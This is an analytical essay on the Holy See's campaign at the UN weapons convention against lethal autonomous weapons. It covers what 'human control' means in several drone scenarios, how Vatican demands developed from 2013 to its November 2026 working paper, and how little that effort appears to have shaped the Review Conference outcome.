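The Holy See's argument does not rule out a weapon whose operator watches the video and approves each strike. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) draws the same line in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, which contrasts remotely controlled drones with weapons that search for targets matching a profile. The case is harder if the software suggests a target every ten seconds and the operator has not rejected one all week. According to PCH24.pl, the Holy See warned in its working paper that relying too heavily on automated assessments can weaken human judgment even under formal oversight. It asked for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible", as quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026).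 An operator who approves every target out of habit would not be exercising that kind of control. The argument does not specify how much time or information an operator needs, so an army cannot use it to determine exactly when approval stops being a decision.

Alternatively, the army could let the drone search for people who match a profile, such as adults carrying rifles near the bridge, and attack them without asking anyone. The argument clearly rules this out, because the drone would select a person from data and nobody would have judged that he should die. He might be wounded or trying to surrender, two of the legal risks the ICRC (2026) raises about autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier also relies on crude signs such as a uniform, but he can hold his fire if he sees the man raise his hands.

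The hardest case is a drone that attacks armoured vehicles in an area of sixteen square kilometres for two hours. Its commander has chosen the place, the time and the type of target. A US Defense Department paper of March 2026, which Craig Hesketh quotes in ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, supports calling that human judgment. According to the paper, judgment "does not require manual human control of the weapon system", only broader involvement in how, when, where and why the army uses it. But the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike. After ninety minutes, for example, a tank's crew may be climbing out to surrender, or a family may be sheltering beside it.

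On a strict reading, the argument excludes this drone too, because nobody decided to kill that crew. Yet the working paper would prohibit only weapons that target people or can be expected to cause accidental casualties, and regulate the rest. The drone fits neither prohibited category well, because it targets the crew's vehicle and their deaths are not accidental. Mandy Balthasar (2026) argues in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* that oversight must cover a weapon's whole life, not just the moment of attack. Such oversight would require the army to test the drone properly and limit where it flies, but it would not settle whether the commander's decision two hours earlier was a decision to kill these particular people.

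## How did the Holy See's demands develop, and what have they achieved?

The Holy See has opposed lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva for more than a decade, but its diplomats have not always agreed on how many weapons a ban should cover. Their latest position, from November 2026, would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the others. The Review Conference that received it ordered neither a ban nor a moratorium.

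### From talks to prohibition, 2013 to 2018

The first statement on record, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013), discusses armed drones and autonomous weapons together. Archbishop Tomasi delivered it at the CCW's annual meeting on 14 November 2013. Governments had not yet formally discussed LAWS, and at that meeting they agreed to hold informal talks the following May.

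When those talks opened, Tomasi noted that delegates had a mandate "simply to discuss" the subject, according to the text Vatican Radio published. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted the Holy See among the first five states to favour a ban, with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan. In November 2014, Tomasi (2014) told the parties that the talks were very important to his delegation.

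In April 2015 he was more specific, saying it would be wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons "that cannot be effectively controlled by humans" (Vatican Radio, 2015). This was already narrower than a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets, because a government could argue that its commanders controlled a particular system effectively.

Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, who succeeded Tomasi in 2016, went further. *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a working paper the Holy See submitted in April that year, contains no such qualification. Jurkovič also told the third round of informal talks that these weapons give a false sense of security, according to Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer* (2016).

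He appealed for a ban again on 22 November 2018. According to Catholic News Agency, he said that precaution and "a responsible attitude of prevention" were the only lasting options. Prevention still seemed possible because most of the weapons under discussion did not yet exist or were not in use.

### The working paper of 2021

In December 2021, the Holy See submitted another working paper to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which it was still citing in Geneva in 2024. The Holy See was now putting its moral case in the negotiators' vocabulary. The expert group had been using the phrase "normative and operational framework" since 2019, and governments could accept it because it might mean a treaty, a political declaration or just a set of good practices.

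That year, after reports of swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones, the Holy See's representative in Geneva called for meaningful human control and spoke of the "unique human capacity for moral judgment", according to Catholic News Agency. Gallagher used the same phrase, his best-known line on the subject, at least four years later in both of his 2025 speeches on LAWS.

InfoVaticana reports that the proposal for an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence also dates from 2021, and that the Holy See revived it in November 2026 as a body to supervise the development of these systems. In 2023 Gallagher had mentioned only the exchange of scientific knowledge. Supervision would be much harder, because inspectors would need to see military software that governments keep secret.

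The 2021 conference did not order negotiations. It told the experts to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus.

### A treaty by 2026

In July 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026, a deadline the Holy See later supported. The treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. That October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed for such a treaty.

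In August 2024, Archbishop Balestrero asked the expert group for a moratorium and called for "a solid legally binding instrument", according to Catholic News World. He welcomed the attention to ethics at a Vienna conference that Austria had hosted that April to build support for new rules.

The Holy See Mission in New York "strongly" welcomed the Secretary-General's date. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, who then led the mission, supported negotiations by 2026 to make it illegal to develop, deploy or use LAWS, LiCAS News reported. He compared the weapons to landmines, which anyone can set off by accident.

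By early 2026 the date was no longer realistic. In February Monsignor Pacho, Gallagher's under-secretary, complained at the Conference on Disarmament that diplomacy based on dialogue and consensus was being replaced. Crux discussed his speech alongside a January memo in which Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wrote that "we must more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy into military planning". Pacho's complaint was slightly awkward because the CCW's consensus rule had helped to delay a treaty.

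A month later, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, said states would realistically miss the deadline, according to ThePrint.

Support for negotiations was growing nonetheless. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. The International Committee of the Red Cross also welcomed the draft, saying in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the text reflected areas where the parties had converged.

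Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal the same month. Silverman reported their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as saying that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway".

According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch later told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September. InfoVaticana gives the date as 3 September, while according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The group agreed on elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch thought the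 report was "significantly watered down", but also counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

According to ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026), Pope Leo asked on 30 October for concrete measures to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and made no exceptions.

### The demands of November 2026

The Holy See's working paper for the Review Conference was more selective than the pope. It contains three demands:

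- a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS;
- a legally binding agreement to regulate and control them;
- a "clear and specific prohibition" on LAWS that target human beings and on those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", in the wording that Catholic Culture quotes.

The Holy See's position has two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. It singles out weapons that target people or endanger them by accident, which would be unnecessary if it wanted to ban them all. InfoVaticana reads the paper the same way. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would normally be regulated, while a drone that searches for people carrying rifles would be illegal.

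The clause on accidental casualties is more unusual. The existing rule of proportionality lets a commander accept some expected civilian deaths. Read literally, the Holy See's rule would forbid a commander to use an autonomous weapon in any attack expected to cause such deaths, which is a stricter standard than the one for a manned bomber.

That clause would also be hard to apply as a ban on a type of weapon, because the danger depends on where and when an army uses the weapon. A drone that attacks a radar on an empty headland may threaten only the radar's crew, but if the radar is on the roof of a block of flats, accidental deaths are easy to foresee. The same drone would be lawful in the first case and prohibited in the second. Inspectors would have to look at how the army had used its drones, because counting them in a warehouse would not show whether it had complied.

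The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a similar ban since 2021. It would cover autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. An army could perhaps test in advance whether a weapon's effects are predictable enough.

The moratorium would be stricter than the treaty that followed it. It would cover all LAWS, so governments would have to stop using some weapons that the treaty might later allow. There is a case for such a broad ban, since nobody can be sure which weapons will be legal until the rules exist, but it also gives a navy that relies on automatic defences a good reason to refuse the moratorium.

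The paper looks like a retreat because it asks for less than the 2016 paper's title suggests, but Tomasi had also wanted to ban only some of these weapons in 2015. The Holy See probably moved towards the approach that Guterres, the Red Cross and many supportive governments had already chosen. A paper for a negotiating conference also has to be more precise than a papal appeal.

### What the Review Conference decided

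The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on Friday the 20th. It ran through the night and finished just before 5am on Saturday, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Catholic Culture gives the 20th as the closing date, and the official record may do the same, since UN records often keep the scheduled date when a meeting overruns.

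Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The parties gave the experts two years to draw up a text but left open whether it would be legally binding. The experts must again work by consensus. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

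The experts' task has advanced somewhat since 2021, when it was to elaborate "possible measures". From 2023 it was to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it is to elaborate "an instrument". But an instrument can still be a non-binding declaration, and five years is a long time to spend on these changes while the weapons improve.

### The American and Russian objections

According to Bot Mutiny, Russian objections prevented a stronger mandate on the last night. But *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, attributes the weak outcome to American opposition as well.

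The United States has long argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. It made the second argument in a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. On this view, which is much the same as Ronald Arkin's, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths by keeping armies from using more accurate weapons. American opposition has also hardened. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on LAWS in 2024 but against the one in 2025.

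Russia also considers existing law sufficient. In a 2017 working paper it argued that states could hardly justify preventive restrictions on weapons that had no working examples, and that such restrictions might hold back civilian technology. The first argument is now harder to defend. Human Rights Watch refers to growing reports that armies are already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and Russia's own war in Ukraine has done much to speed up their development. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes a Russian diplomat as saying "We understand that for many delegations the priority is human control", which implies that it was not Moscow's priority.

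### Has the Holy See changed anything?

There is no public evidence that any government changed its position on lethal autonomous weapons because of the Holy See. The treaty the Holy See wanted by 2026 does not exist, and none of the leading military powers has adopted the moratorium it proposed.

Few ideas in the negotiations appear to have started with the Holy See, also. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for national moratoriums on lethal autonomous robots in the spring of 2013, months before Tomasi's first statement to the CCW. The 2026 deadline came from Guterres, and the Red Cross proposed a ban on targeting people five years before the Holy See's latest working paper. The AI organisation seems to be the Holy See's own proposal, but the Review Conference's mandate does not create one.

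The Holy See has not led the diplomatic effort either. It is not among the seven states that Bot Mutiny names as leading the push for a treaty. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint working paper on behalf of 44 delegations, which did not include the Holy See. Its absence doesn't indicate disagreement, since it often prefers to speak for itself. But its own paper for the Review Conference is dated 19 November, according to *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (Payne, 2026). The conference had only one scheduled day left by then, so the paper can hardly have shaped much of the bargaining, although the Holy See's diplomats may have made the same points in the room earlier in the week.

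The large Catholic populations in most of the seven leading states are weak evidence of Catholic influence. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico have long worked for disarmament and also led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty. Catholic countries do not reliably follow the Holy See on weapons. Poland and Lithuania, which both have Catholic majorities, have left the landmine treaty that the Holy See strongly supports, because they fear a Russian attack.

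The Holy See may have had more influence in private. Papal ambassadors talk to governments worldwide, and Gallagher meets many foreign ministers, but these conversations rarely leave a public record. A minister who already favoured a treaty may have found it easier to defend at home after a pope had asked for one. A historian would need diplomatic cables, or testimony from officials involved in the decision, to show this.

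The experts' next drafts could provide better evidence of the Holy See's influence. Many governments and campaigners want to ban weapons that target people, so the appearance of that rule in a draft would prove little. The clause on accidental human casualties is more distinctive. If delegations began to propose it in similar words, they might have taken it from the Holy See's paper.
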